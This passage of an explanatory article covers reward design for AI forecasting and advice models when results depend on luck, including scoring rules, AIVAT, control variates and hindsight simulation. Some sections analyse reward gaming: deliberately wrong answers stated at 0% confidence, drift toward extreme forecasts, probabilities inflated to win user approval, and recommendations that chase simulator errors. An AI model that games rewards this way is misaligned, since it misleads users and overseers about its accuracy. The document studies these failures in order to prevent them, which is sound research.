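A randomised trial removes confounding by assigning treatments at random, so sicker patients are equally likely to end up in either group, even if no one has measured how sick they are. The 2005 trial of antibiotics for cough is therefore better evidence about ratings than the much larger telemedicine studies.

A chatbot already randomises some of its advice, so two users who describe the same symptoms may get different recommendations by chance. Details they left out can't have affected which one they got, so comparing their results is fair on average. Medical records lack this protection because doctors base treatment partly on what they see at the bedside, and some of that is never recorded.

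The comparison is no longer fair if the developer looks only at users who followed the advice, because users choose whether to follow it. In the antibiotic trial, 16% of the patients who weren't offered antibiotics took them anyway, but the researchers still compared the groups as they were randomly assigned. Randomisation also can't make up for missing results. Only 70% of the patients in that trial returned complete symptom diaries, and a chatbot's users have less reason to report back.

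Randomisation does not reduce luck either. As with the recovery rates of 90% and 85%, the number of patients needed depends on the size of the difference. If a sepsis model reduced mortality from 13% to 5%, a trial with about 200 patients per group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it reduced mortality from 13% to 12%, the trial would need about 17,000 patients per group for the same chance. Such a trial would test only one complete set of recommendations against ordinary care. It would not show which of the 25 dose combinations, at which point in the illness, had saved the additional patients.

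## Does it help to score the probabilities a model states?

Profit and survival depend on luck, so they make poor rewards for a single piece of advice. Developers can instead ask the model how likely an event is, wait to see whether it happens, and score the stated probability. Luck still affects the outcome, but with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, the model gets the best average reward by stating the event's true probability.

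### Why bluffing loses on average

Suppose a share has a 60% chance of rising. A forecast of 100% has a Brier loss of 0 if the share rises and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.40. A forecast of 60% has a loss of 0.16 if the share rises and 0.36 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.24. The 100% forecast scores better in 60% of single trials, but only by 0.16, and it scores worse by 0.64 in the rest.

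The same holds for any event. If the true chance is p and the model says q, then

average loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the model's error. The second is the loss from luck, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. The second term can be as large as 0.25, but it doesn't depend on q, so their sum is always lowest when q equals p.

Luck affects how long it takes to see which stated probability is better. By the usual formula, it would take about 23 independent events to show that saying 100% is worse than saying 60%, but about 1,500 to show that saying 65% is worse than saying 60%. Training on Brier scores should therefore correct gross overconfidence much sooner than small errors.

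The logarithmic score has the same optimum but penalizes confident mistakes more. A model loses 4.6 points if it assigns 99% to an outcome that doesn't happen, 6.9 points if it assigns 99.9%, and an infinite number if it assigns 100%.

### Training on resolved events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a model with 14 billion parameters. Their questions came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before the market closed, gave the model news headlines from before that date and asked for a probability. The model saw each question only once, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes.

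The test used 1,265 later questions. The untrained model had an average loss of 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, a much larger model released in 2024, had 0.202. The best trained version had a loss of 0.190. It had learned from about 100,000 questions, most of them computer-generated, and averaged seven forecasts for each test question. Polymarket's prices had a loss of 0.151, so the model still did much worse than the bettors.

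In a simulation, the trained model bet on one share in every test market and made $52 on a total stake of $433, while o1 made $39. If the market's prices were right and the bets were independent, the total profit would have a standard deviation of about $14. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the $52 profit, but it could explain the $13 lead over o1. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market price implied a chance between 40% and 60%.

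### When the model also chooses the answer

In Polymarket questions, someone else has chosen the event. But if a model gives its own answer and then states its confidence in it, a calibration reward can reward wrong answers. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has no Brier loss.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by also rewarding correct answers:

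reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

The same correction can fail with the logarithmic score. The table shows the average reward for a model that states its confidence honestly:

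| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score only | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward than an honest attempt unless the attempt has at least a 65% chance of being right. This would be a serious problem in investing, where few honest predictions are that likely to be right.

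Damani and colleagues prove that the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the most its loss can exceed the loss for a wrong answer at the same stated confidence, q. For the Brier score, this gap is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed reward is large enough. Limiting stated probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% would cap the gap, but the reward would still have to be about 7 points.

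They tested their reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, using questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the training questions, they removed some or all of the paragraphs it needed. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. Adding the Brier term reduced the gap to 3 points, with about the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training). The model's stated confidence was much less reliable on six other sets of questions, where the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before either kind of training.

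*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem in another way. The model first answers a trivia question, then states its confidence from 0 to 10. A logarithmic reward, capped to avoid infinite losses, trains only the confidence step. The model therefore can't gain by answering badly on purpose, but it also doesn't learn to answer better. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report much better calibration, including on medical questions the model hadn't trained on.

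Both experiments used questions that already had a right answer, so the uncertainty came from missing knowledge rather than luck. The same mathematics applies when the uncertainty comes from luck, but a developer can check a trivia answer immediately and has to wait to check a share price forecast.

### AlphaBet

AlphaBet, the system Ye and colleagues used to study GRPO's normalisation, also trains a model to find its own evidence. Training starts from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The model searches a news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and gives a probability for each possible outcome. It does this on several dates before the event resolves, and on each date it has access only to articles published by then.

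The training set had 1,028 Polymarket events, which gave 3,965 combinations of event and forecast date. All forecast dates came after GLM-4.5-Air's release, so the model couldn't have memorised the outcomes. The model made 16 separate attempts for each event and date. The reward was the negative Brier score, with small penalties for badly formatted answers. Training compared each attempt only with others from the same date.

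Using several dates gives the model more situations to learn from, but the 3,965 tasks still have only 1,028 independent outcomes, or fewer if some events depended on one another.

Ye and colleagues prove that a forecaster's *regret*, its average shortfall from the best possible forecast, is the sum of two gaps. The *information gap* comes from evidence in the archive that the forecaster failed to find. The *reporting gap* comes from stating the wrong probability given the evidence it did find.

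For example, suppose the model finds the same few articles in two equally common situations. The full archive would support a forecast of 80% in one and 40% in the other. From the articles alone, the right forecast is 60%, but the model says 75%. On the ordinary Brier scale, its average loss has three parts:

| Source of loss | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.2000 |
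| Information gap | average of (0.8 − 0.6)² and (0.4 − 0.6)² | 0.0400 |
| Reporting gap | (0.75 − 0.6)² | 0.0225 |

Luck accounts for most of the loss, but only the other two parts depend on what the model does.

The test set had 230 events that closed between March and May 2026. Because many events had more than two possible outcomes, Ye and colleagues summed the squared errors over each event's outcomes, giving a loss between 0 and 2. Training reduced the average loss from 0.731 to 0.626; giving every outcome the same probability would give 0.771. The outcome the model rated most likely occurred in 50.5% of events after training, up from 41.6%. On FutureX, another set of forecasting questions, the loss fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

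A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. Training on several dates helped early forecasts most, with an improvement of 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away and 0.017 within the last three days. A version that carried notes from one date to the next did no better than one that started afresh. The researchers suggest this was because the model was not rewarded for notes that improved later forecasts.

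To see which gap had narrowed, they saved the articles that the model found before and after training, and gave both sets to several models that couldn't search:

| Average loss | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better use of the same articles reduced the loss by about 0.06, compared with about 0.015 from better articles, so most of the improvement came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. Without articles, the untrained model did worse than if it had assigned equal probabilities, a sign of overconfidence that training largely corrected. The better articles also helped GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training.

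AlphaBet still did worse than the bettors. On a typical question, the market's probability for the actual outcome was about 1.5 times AlphaBet's and 2.1 times the untrained model's.

### Drift towards 0% and 100%

A proper score can lose its benefit inside the training algorithm. As Bereket and Leskovec showed, dividing rewards by their standard deviation makes forecasts overconfident. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet with and without this division, using two different scores as the reward, and compared the average Brier losses:

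| Reward used in training | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Both versions with division scored worse than the untrained model (0.731), and one scored worse than equal probabilities would. Unusable answers explain part of the difference in the first row, where 121 of 3,188 answers were unusable with division and 3 without. They don't explain the difference in the second row, where they were about equally rare with and without division. Neither comparison showed a significant difference in how often the favourite outcome came true.

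Turtel and colleagues had reported the same problem in 2025. When they expanded training to 100,000 questions, some models that used the division drifted towards forecasts of 0% and 100%. In one such model, 39.3% of forecasts were within 10 points of either extreme, compared with 7.9% in a model trained without the division. The first model put the probability that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron at exactly zero. If the true chance was 2%, a forecast of zero would add only 0.0004 to the average Brier loss, so the score barely penalizes such errors.

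The model trained without the division instead began to switch between English and Chinese or write broken sentences in some answers. The Brier score does not penalize this because it depends only on the final number. After the researchers added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, a model trained on the larger set made 13.1% of its forecasts near the extremes and wrote fewer unreadable answers.

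Forecasts don't always drift early in training. *FutureWorld* trained three small models with GRPO for eight days, and their calibration gradually improved. But those eight days supplied only about 2,600 resolved questions, so the experiment can't show what would happen after 100,000.

### Questions that never resolve

*FutureWorld* collects 500 questions each evening about events due the next day and looks up the results 24 hours later. Over five days, it couldn't find a result for 35.65% of questions because a source was late or an event had been postponed or cancelled. It discards these questions.

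These missing results can bias training, just as the missing reports from users who lost money can. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the result is always available if it happens but only half the time if it doesn't. Among the questions with available results, the event happens 67% of the time, so the Brier score would train the model to predict 67%.

Turtel and colleagues guarded against a similar error in their test set. A question such as "Will this happen by December?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a collection of resolved questions contains too many yes answers. They kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had already passed.

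Probabilities stated in advice are harder to score than forecasts of news events. A share has a price every day, but whether someone should invest or pay off a mortgage early might not be clear for decades. A patient who takes an antibiotic never finds out what would have happened without it. A developer can score forecasts about shares the user didn't buy, but not forecasts about treatments the patient didn't have.

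### A good forecast can come with bad advice

Most users want to know what to do, and an accurate probability doesn't guarantee a good recommendation. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the M6 forecasting competition as evidence that predicting well is different from making profitable decisions.

In the earlier example, advice A gains 1 with a 90% chance and loses 20 otherwise, while advice B gains 2 or loses 1 with equal chances. Suppose a model chooses one of them and honestly states the chance of a profit. If a profit counts as being right, Damani and colleagues' reward averages 0.81 for A and 0.25 for B. Because the reward favours predictable results regardless of their size, training would teach the model to recommend A, which loses 1.1 on average.

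The developer could prevent this by choosing the questions and also asking about the size of the result. For each option, the model would give a probability for every range of gains and losses, and the developer would train it on those probabilities using the multi-outcome Brier score. A simple calculation would then show that A's stated probabilities imply an average loss.

A calibrated forecast can also be useless. A model that gives every share a 50% chance of rising would be close to calibrated, but it couldn't help anyone choose. A model that correctly gave the chipmaker tip a 53.3% chance of making money would have an average loss of 0.2489, compared with 0.25 for always giving 50%. Showing that difference would take about 3,500 independent tips. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, also warn that forecasters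 can earn rewards without learning to reason properly, because questions often have only two possible answers.

### Adding the user's stakes

The right recommendation depends on the user as well as the odds. If the user would gain G when an investment succeeds and lose L when it fails, buying is worthwhile when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

Suppose a share has a 60% chance of gaining 8% and otherwise loses 10%. Buying it makes money on average if the chance of a gain is above 10/18, or 56%, so the model should recommend buying. Another user needs the money for next month's rent, so a loss would hurt twice as much. For that user, the chance of a gain would have to be above 20/28, or 71%, so the model should advise against buying, even though the odds are the same.

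A developer could therefore reward the recommendation and the odds separately. Before the result is known, a program can check whether the recommendation follows from the stated odds and the user's stakes. Once it is known, a proper scoring rule can measure the accuracy of the odds. If the share falls, the first user's advice still gets full marks for consistency, and the 60% forecast incurs the usual loss of 0.36. None of the forecasting teams above trained a model this way. The developer would also need to learn the user's real stakes, because a model that estimates them itself could choose estimates that justify its recommendation.

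The developer could also check the model's probabilities for contradictions without waiting for results. Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar questions, their model's confidence in competing answers often added up to more than 100%. An investment model might give a share a 60% chance of rising and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of falling.

Stakes also offer a way to choose between scoring rules. Suppose users act whenever the stated probability q exceeds their threshold t. Acting when the event doesn't happen costs them t, and failing to act when it does costs 1 − t. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average cost is

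(1 − q)² / 2 if the event happens, and q² / 2 if it doesn't

This is half the Brier loss, so the Brier score suits a population in which every threshold is equally common. Patients with signs of sepsis should go to hospital even if the chance that they have it is small, so a medical chatbot might need a scoring rule that gives more weight to errors at low probabilities.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five proper rules, including two that concentrate on part of the scale. They trained the same 120-billion-parameter model with each rule on 7,076 questions about news events, without dividing by the standard deviation, and tested it on 965 others:

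| Rule used in training | Brier loss | Average calibration gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.7 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 4.3 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 5.4 |
| More weight on low probabilities | 0.1677 | 4.5 |
| More weight near 50% | 0.1731 | 9.5 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 11.0 |

All five rules have the same optimum in theory, but training with them produced different forecasters. The rule that focused on probabilities near 50%, where many investment decisions fall, did worst. This doesn't prove it would be bad for investors, because the test covered the whole scale and the table has only one training run per rule. When the researchers repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs, the small differences in overall performance varied from run to run.

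### If users also rate the forecasts

A developer may want advice that is both calibrated and popular, and so reward both. Suppose predicted approval rises steadily with the stated probability, at a rate a, and counts towards the reward with weight w. The model then earns the most by stating

q = p + w × a / 2

For example, if saying 100% instead of 60% raises predicted approval by 20 percentage points, a is 0.5. With a weight of 0.2 on approval, the model would learn to say 65% when the true probability is 60%. With a weight of 1, it would say 85%. The Brier score limits the exaggeration, but any positive weight on approval causes some.

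The size of the effect would depend on how strongly users prefer extreme probabilities, and experiments by Gaertig and Simmons and by Price and Stone gave conflicting evidence on this.

Developers could keep user approval from affecting the stated probability by reversing Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method. The model would state its probability before explaining it, and developers would train the probability only with the scoring rule and the explanation only with user ratings. The explanation could still oversell the probability, for instance by calling a 53% chance of profit a rare opportunity, without changing the Brier score.

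## Can luck be subtracted from a result before it is used as a reward?

Some of the luck in a result is visible afterwards. Poker players can see which cards came, investors can see what the market did, and medical notes show how ill a patient was at the start. A developer who knows how much that luck added to the result, and how much it adds on average, can subtract the difference from the result and use the rest as the reward.

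### Control variates

Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a *control variate*. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, a paper on evaluating poker players, give the general formula:

adjusted result = r − c × (w − ω)

Here r is the result, w is the measured piece of luck, ω is its known average, and c is how far the result typically moves when w moves by one unit. Since w − ω averages zero, the adjusted result has the same average as the original. With the best choice of c,

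variance of adjusted result = (1 − ρ²) × variance of original result

where ρ is the correlation between w and r. If ρ is 0.9, the variance falls to 19% of what it was. The required sample shrinks in the same proportion, so the poker player who needed 124,500 hands would need about 23,700. If ρ is 0.5, the player would still need about 93,400.

A poor adjustment can add noise. If w varies as much as the result but their correlation is only 0.3, subtracting w − ω in full (c = 1) raises the variance by 40%.

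The method works only if the quantity subtracted averages zero whatever the model advised, and the simplest way to ensure this is to measure something the advice couldn't influence. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays a team game with a stranger, Megan. Alice makes mistakes, but Megan is very good. Alice had assumed their chance of winning was 50%, so a win would seem to reflect well on her play. Once she accounts for Megan's skill, the expected chance of winning rises close to 100%, and she deserves almost no credit for a win. This adjustment is fair because Alice's play didn't affect Megan's skill.

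Breaking the condition removes skill along with luck. Suppose good medical advice ends a fever by day three in 80% of patients, and worse advice does so in 60%. Whichever advice they followed, 95% of patients without a fever on day three recover within a week, compared with 70% of those who still have one. Overall, 90% of patients recover within a week on the good advice and 85% on the worse advice.

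If a developer adjusts for fever on day three because it predicts recovery, the two kinds of advice will look equally good. The better advice worked by reducing fever, so the adjustment hides its benefit. Both kinds have a recovery rate of 70% among patients with a fever that day and 95% among those without one. The developer could safely adjust for the patient's temperature before the advice was given.

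### AIVAT in poker

Poker suits this approach because the rules fix the probability of every card. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to adjust a player's winnings for luck. The method starts with a rough estimate of each position's value. After each card, it compares the new position's value with the average value over all the cards that could have come, then subtracts the difference from the player's winnings.

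Suppose a player has bet 100 chips and one card remains to be dealt. The player has a one in four chance of winning 100 and otherwise loses 100, so the position is worth −50 on average. If the value estimates are exact, AIVAT subtracts 150 from a win and adds 50 to a loss, so the adjusted result is −50 whichever card comes.

The estimates don't have to be exact. Suppose they are +60 after a winning card and −80 after a losing one, for an average of −45 when weighted by the odds. A win then becomes 100 − (60 + 45) = −5, and a loss becomes −100 − (−80 + 45) = −65. These still average −50, but the gap between them shrinks from 200 chips to 60. Burch and colleagues prove that the average stays correct for any fixed set of estimates, so a player can't gain by adapting their play to the method.

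Players also add chance to the game, because good players vary their play at random, for example by bluffing occasionally. If the evaluator knows a player's strategy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, AIVAT can treat the player's random choices like cards. It can also average over other private cards the player might have held, because the opponent couldn't see the player's cards and would have acted the same way.

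Burch and colleagues tested these adjustments on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a fairly weak program played itself. The last column applies the same savings to the 124,500-hand example:

| Adjustment | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.96 | 124,500 |
| Cards | 21.29 | 83,700 |
| Cards and some alternative outcomes | 16.07 | 47,700 |
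| Full AIVAT | 8.10 | 12,100 |

Full AIVAT therefore does better than a control variate with a correlation of 0.9, but adjusting for the cards is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.57. Even reaching 0.57 requires valuing each card in light of the betting. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, trained a neural network to predict the profit from a hand using only the cards. In about 150,000 hands against DeepStack, a strong poker program, the cards typically explained 0–2% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.14. A strong hand may win little if the opponent folds, and a lot if the opponent also has good cards and keeps betting.

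AIVAT has let researchers draw firmer conclusions from matches against professionals. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the program beat 33 professionals by an average of 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands over 44,852 hands, more than 4 standard errors above zero. With AIVAT, the average was 48.6, more than 20 standard errors above zero. AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, which improved precision as much as playing about 44 times as many hands would have. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that AIVAT works better when the value estimates are better, and that DeepStack's own estimates worked well for this.

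Eleven of the professionals completed 3,000 hands each, and with AIVAT this was enough to show that DeepStack was better than ten of them. An earlier program, Claudico, had lost to professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, but without AIVAT that result was only borderline statistically significant.

Adjusting for luck can turn a loss into a win. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It lost an average of 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, but Brown (2019) reports an estimated win of 4.8 after AIVAT adjusted for luck, with a standard error of 2.5. This is 1.92 standard errors above zero, just short of the usual 1.96, though it passed the study's one-sided test (p = 0.028). Using the actual winnings as a reward would have trained a program to avoid play that was probably good.

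Brown couldn't apply AIVAT to the human players because no one knew their strategies. Developers of language models have an advantage, since they can calculate the probability that a model assigns to its answers, but they don't know the probability that a user will follow the advice.

Kim and Sandholm show that evaluators must also fix the value estimates before seeing the results. For the Pluribus hands, they chose estimates that made the adjusted results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other estimates, they could "prove" both that every player had won and that every player had lost. A developer who tuned luck estimates on the same results those estimates were meant to correct would risk the same kind of error.

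Estimates learned from other hands avoid this problem but may not help much. When Kim and Sandholm trained a value function on small samples and tested it on different hands, the standard error for Pluribus rose from 8.8 big blinds per 100 hands with no adjustment to 9.9. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates reduced it to 7.5. At that level, the same precision takes about 27% fewer hands than with no adjustment. The 43% reduction they report is relative to the version with equal weights.

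### Benchmarks in investing

The usual control variate in investing is the market's return. The figure of 96 years to prove a fund manager's 2% edge already includes this adjustment, because it is calculated from tracking error, which measures how much the gap between the fund's return and the market's varies. Without a benchmark, proving the edge would take about 311 years if the fund's own returns had a standard deviation of 18% a year.

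A benchmark removes less luck from the return on a single share. If the chipmaker's returns have a correlation of 0.5 with the market, the best adjustment for the market still leaves 75% of their variance. The remaining variance includes luck such as the surprise contract, which affects the chipmaker without moving the market.

The developer also needs the right value of c, because some shares react more strongly to the market than others. Suppose the market does 4 points better than its average, and the chipmaker typically moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. Good luck in the market then added 6 points to the chipmaker's return. A developer who subtracts only 4 leaves 2 points of luck in the reward, and the same error affects the reward from everyone who followed the tip that month. Training would favour risky shares after a good month for the market and safer ones after a bad month.

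Other risks don't appear in a market index. Shares in small companies can rise or fall together while the index barely moves. Profits from selling insurance against a crash also look like skill until the crash comes. Fama and French reduced this problem by comparing each fund with a passive portfolio that took similar risks, but a developer can match only the risks they have identified.

A benchmark that is too narrow removes skill as well as luck. Suppose a model correctly judges that chipmakers will beat the market by an average of 3% and recommends one of them. If the developer subtracts the return of an index of chipmakers, the model gets no credit for choosing the industry. This breaks the condition for a control variate, because the model's advice determined which index the developer subtracted. Subtracting the whole market's return instead would keep that credit, but it would also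 keep the luck that affects chipmakers as a group. The developer has to decide in advance whether choosing an industry is part of the skill that training should reward.

Another approach compares the recommended share with one the model could have recommended instead, so that luck affecting both equally cancels out. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests a method based on such comparisons in an artificial task with 100 steps. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent earns a reward. On the luck branch, the agent has a 50% chance of an early reward, whatever it does. An agent that takes the correct last action earns about twice as much on average from the skill branch as from the luck branch.

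Without added noise, several standard methods did as well as the new one or better. With heavy noise, the new method beat them all because both sides of each comparison had the same noise. Developers of investment AI can make similar comparisons using share prices, but developers of medical AI can't see how the same patient would have fared on different advice.

### Severity in medicine

A medical developer can instead subtract the result expected for someone equally ill. In the back-pain example, the painkiller and stretching groups ended the week with the pain levels expected without effective treatment, so both treatments correctly get an adjusted score of zero.

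Adjusting for severity can also reduce the number of patients needed for a randomised comparison. If initial severity scores have a correlation of 0.5 with recovery, the earlier example needs about 510 patients per group instead of 680. Here the adjustment only reduces noise, because random assignment already makes the comparison fair.

In ordinary medical records, adjusting for severity also has to remove bias, which is harder. As in the sepsis records, there may be almost no untreated patients as ill as the treated ones, and doctors may have acted on signs they never recorded.

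Adjustment is harder when treatment continues over time. A sepsis patient's blood pressure after four hours partly reflects the first dose of fluid, and the doctor uses it to choose the second. If the developer adjusts for that blood pressure, the estimate loses some of the first dose's benefit, as it did with the fever on day three. Without the adjustment, the second dose looks worse than it is because doctors gave more fluid to sicker patients. The developer has to evaluate each decision by adjusting only for what was known when the doctor made it.

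### Splitting a result into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, extend this idea to any sequence of decisions and chance events. They treat chance as a second player, "nature", which chooses what happens after each of the agent's actions. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones,

result = average result + sum of skill terms + sum of luck terms

A skill term measures how much an action changed the expected result compared with the agent's usual behaviour, which is called the action's advantage. A luck term measures how much the chance event that followed changed the expected result compared with the average of all the events that could have followed.

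In one of their examples, an agent first chooses between "up", which earns 1, and "down", which earns nothing. A fair coin then adds 1 for heads or nothing for tails. If the agent picks "up" half the time, its average result is 1.

| Choice and coin | Result | Average | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, heads | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Up, tails | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Down, heads | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
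| Down, tails | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Choosing "up" and getting tails has the same result as choosing "down" and getting heads, because good luck with the coin makes up for the worse choice. Rewarding skill alone would reinforce "up" however the coin landed.

The split also works when nature's possible moves and their probabilities depend on what the agent did. The luck term still averages zero after every action because the method recalculates the average each time. AIVAT uses the same principle when it adjusts for cards dealt after a bet.

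Pan and Schölkopf's algorithm estimates the average, skill and luck together, so that the three add up to the observed results. They tested it on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari video games, using data that included games played by earlier versions of the agent. In games without randomness, including the luck term made no difference. In games with randomness, agents trained with both terms scored best, followed by those trained with only the skill term and then those trained with neither.

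To calculate luck, the algorithm needs the probability of each of nature's moves. In the video games, a neural network learned to approximate these probabilities, which made training slower and more complicated. A network would have far less data to learn from in markets, because the same month can't be replayed thousands of times. If its probabilities are wrong, some luck will be counted as skill. The error does little harm if it affects every choice equally, but otherwise it favours the choices whose expected results the network overestimated.

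### Rating simulated futures

*RLHS* uses *hindsight simulation*, which changes what raters see instead of adjusting their ratings afterwards. A language model simulates the consequences of the user's decision, and the rater sees them before judging the advice. The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots with simulated raters but tested them on 200 people. Each participant had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with an 8K screen. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers then chose whether to keep the product. The study scored actual benefit as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with the highest score for the lowest price.

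| Average | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' first ratings of the two chatbots barely differed, although one was much more useful. The differences in benefit and regret were large, but the study covered only ten shopping scenarios with pre-written replies, so it provides less evidence about the chatbots than 200 separate conversations would.

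One simulated outcome was enough in the shop because luck had little effect there. If a simulation shows the chipmaker's shares falling 6%, the rater learns almost as little about the advice as from a real fall. Using a single simulated future would therefore reintroduce luck and the outcome bias that comes with it.

A developer could easily run many simulations. The average return over 100 independent simulated fortnights would have a standard error of 0.6%, compared with 6% for one. Averaging ratings instead of returns would also remove the luck, but raters would still react more strongly to wins than to losses. In the earlier gambling example, encouraging a bet that loses money on average raised the average rating from 6 to 6.2, and simulating more futures wouldn't change that.

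Showing the rater all the futures at once would probably work better. A rater who learns that 30 of 100 simulated users doubled their money and 70 lost their stake has no single result to react to. The developer could also use the average return as the reward, without any rating. Liang and colleagues didn't test either approach in a setting where luck dominates.

Running more simulations also can't correct errors in the simulator. If it overestimates the returns of small chipmakers by 2 points, the average of many simulated futures will contain the same error, and training will favour recommending them. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors give the chatbot no reason to deceive users, because its claims don't affect the simulated outcomes. But its recommendations do affect those outcomes, so it could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

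### Correcting for known error rates

Noise-corrected GRPO doesn't try to measure the luck in each result. It uses two error rates: how often bad answers get a reward (a) and how often good answers don't (b). El Mansouri and colleagues replace each yes-or-no reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

This makes the average reward 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. For the chipmaker tip, a is 50%, because worthless tips make money half the time, and b is 46.7%. A profit then gets a reward of about +15 and a loss about −15. A good tip gets +15 slightly more often than −15, so its reward averages 1.

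The correction restores the size of the signal but magnifies the luck by the same factor, so showing that the good tips make money more often would still take about 1,700 tips of each kind. The correction helps when training includes a fixed KL penalty. In the earlier example, that penalty held the model to recommending the good tip 53% of the time. With corrected rewards and enough data, the model would recommend it 98% of the time.

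GRPO normally cancels the correction, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes any change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore omit the division or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. If the division is omitted and every prompt has the same error rates, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, which has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

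Their largest gain with an existing reward model came from training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on school mathematics. The reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Correcting for these errors raised accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%.

They also added artificial errors to otherwise perfect rewards. In the noisiest test, wrong answers got a reward 40% of the time and right answers 50% of the time. Accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B, another small model, fell from 74.3% to 48.4%, and the correction brought it back to only 56.3%. Llama-3.2-1B recovered less than 4 of the 31 points it had lost. The rewards for chipmaker tips would be even less informative, with a gap of 3.3 points between the two reward rates instead of 10.

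The error rates are also hard to estimate without known right answers. To estimate b alone to within a percentage point, an investment developer would need about 9,600 independent tips already known to be good. An error of 4 points could make the estimated gap negative, and the correction would then reward losses.

### What each method must know in advance

| Method | What the developer must know | What happens if this is wrong |
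|---|---|---|
| AIVAT | The probability of every card, the strategy of at least one player and a rough value for each position | Poor values add noise, but wrong probabilities cause bias |
| Benchmark | Which risks the advice takes and how strongly they affect returns | Training rewards hidden risks |
| Severity adjustment | How ill patients were before the advice and how such patients usually fare | Training favours treatments given to healthier patients |
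| Skill–luck split | How likely each possible event was after each choice | Some luck counts as skill |
| Hindsight simulation | How to simulate realistic consequences | Training favours advice that the simulator overrates |
| Noise correction | How often good advice fails and bad advice succeeds | The signal becomes too strong, too weak or reversed |

Poker's rules supply the probabilities that AIVAT needs, so its users only have to estimate the values, and errors in those estimates don't cause bias. Developers of an investment AI have to estimate the probabilities too. Suppose the surprise contract would add 10 points to the chipmaker's return, and the developer thinks it had a 20% chance of happening. The developer subtracts 8 points if it happens and adds 2 if it doesn't. If the true chance was only 10%, this adjustment adds an average of 1 point to the tip's reward, twice what the tip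 is worth.

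## Can expert judgement correct what results and ratings get wrong?

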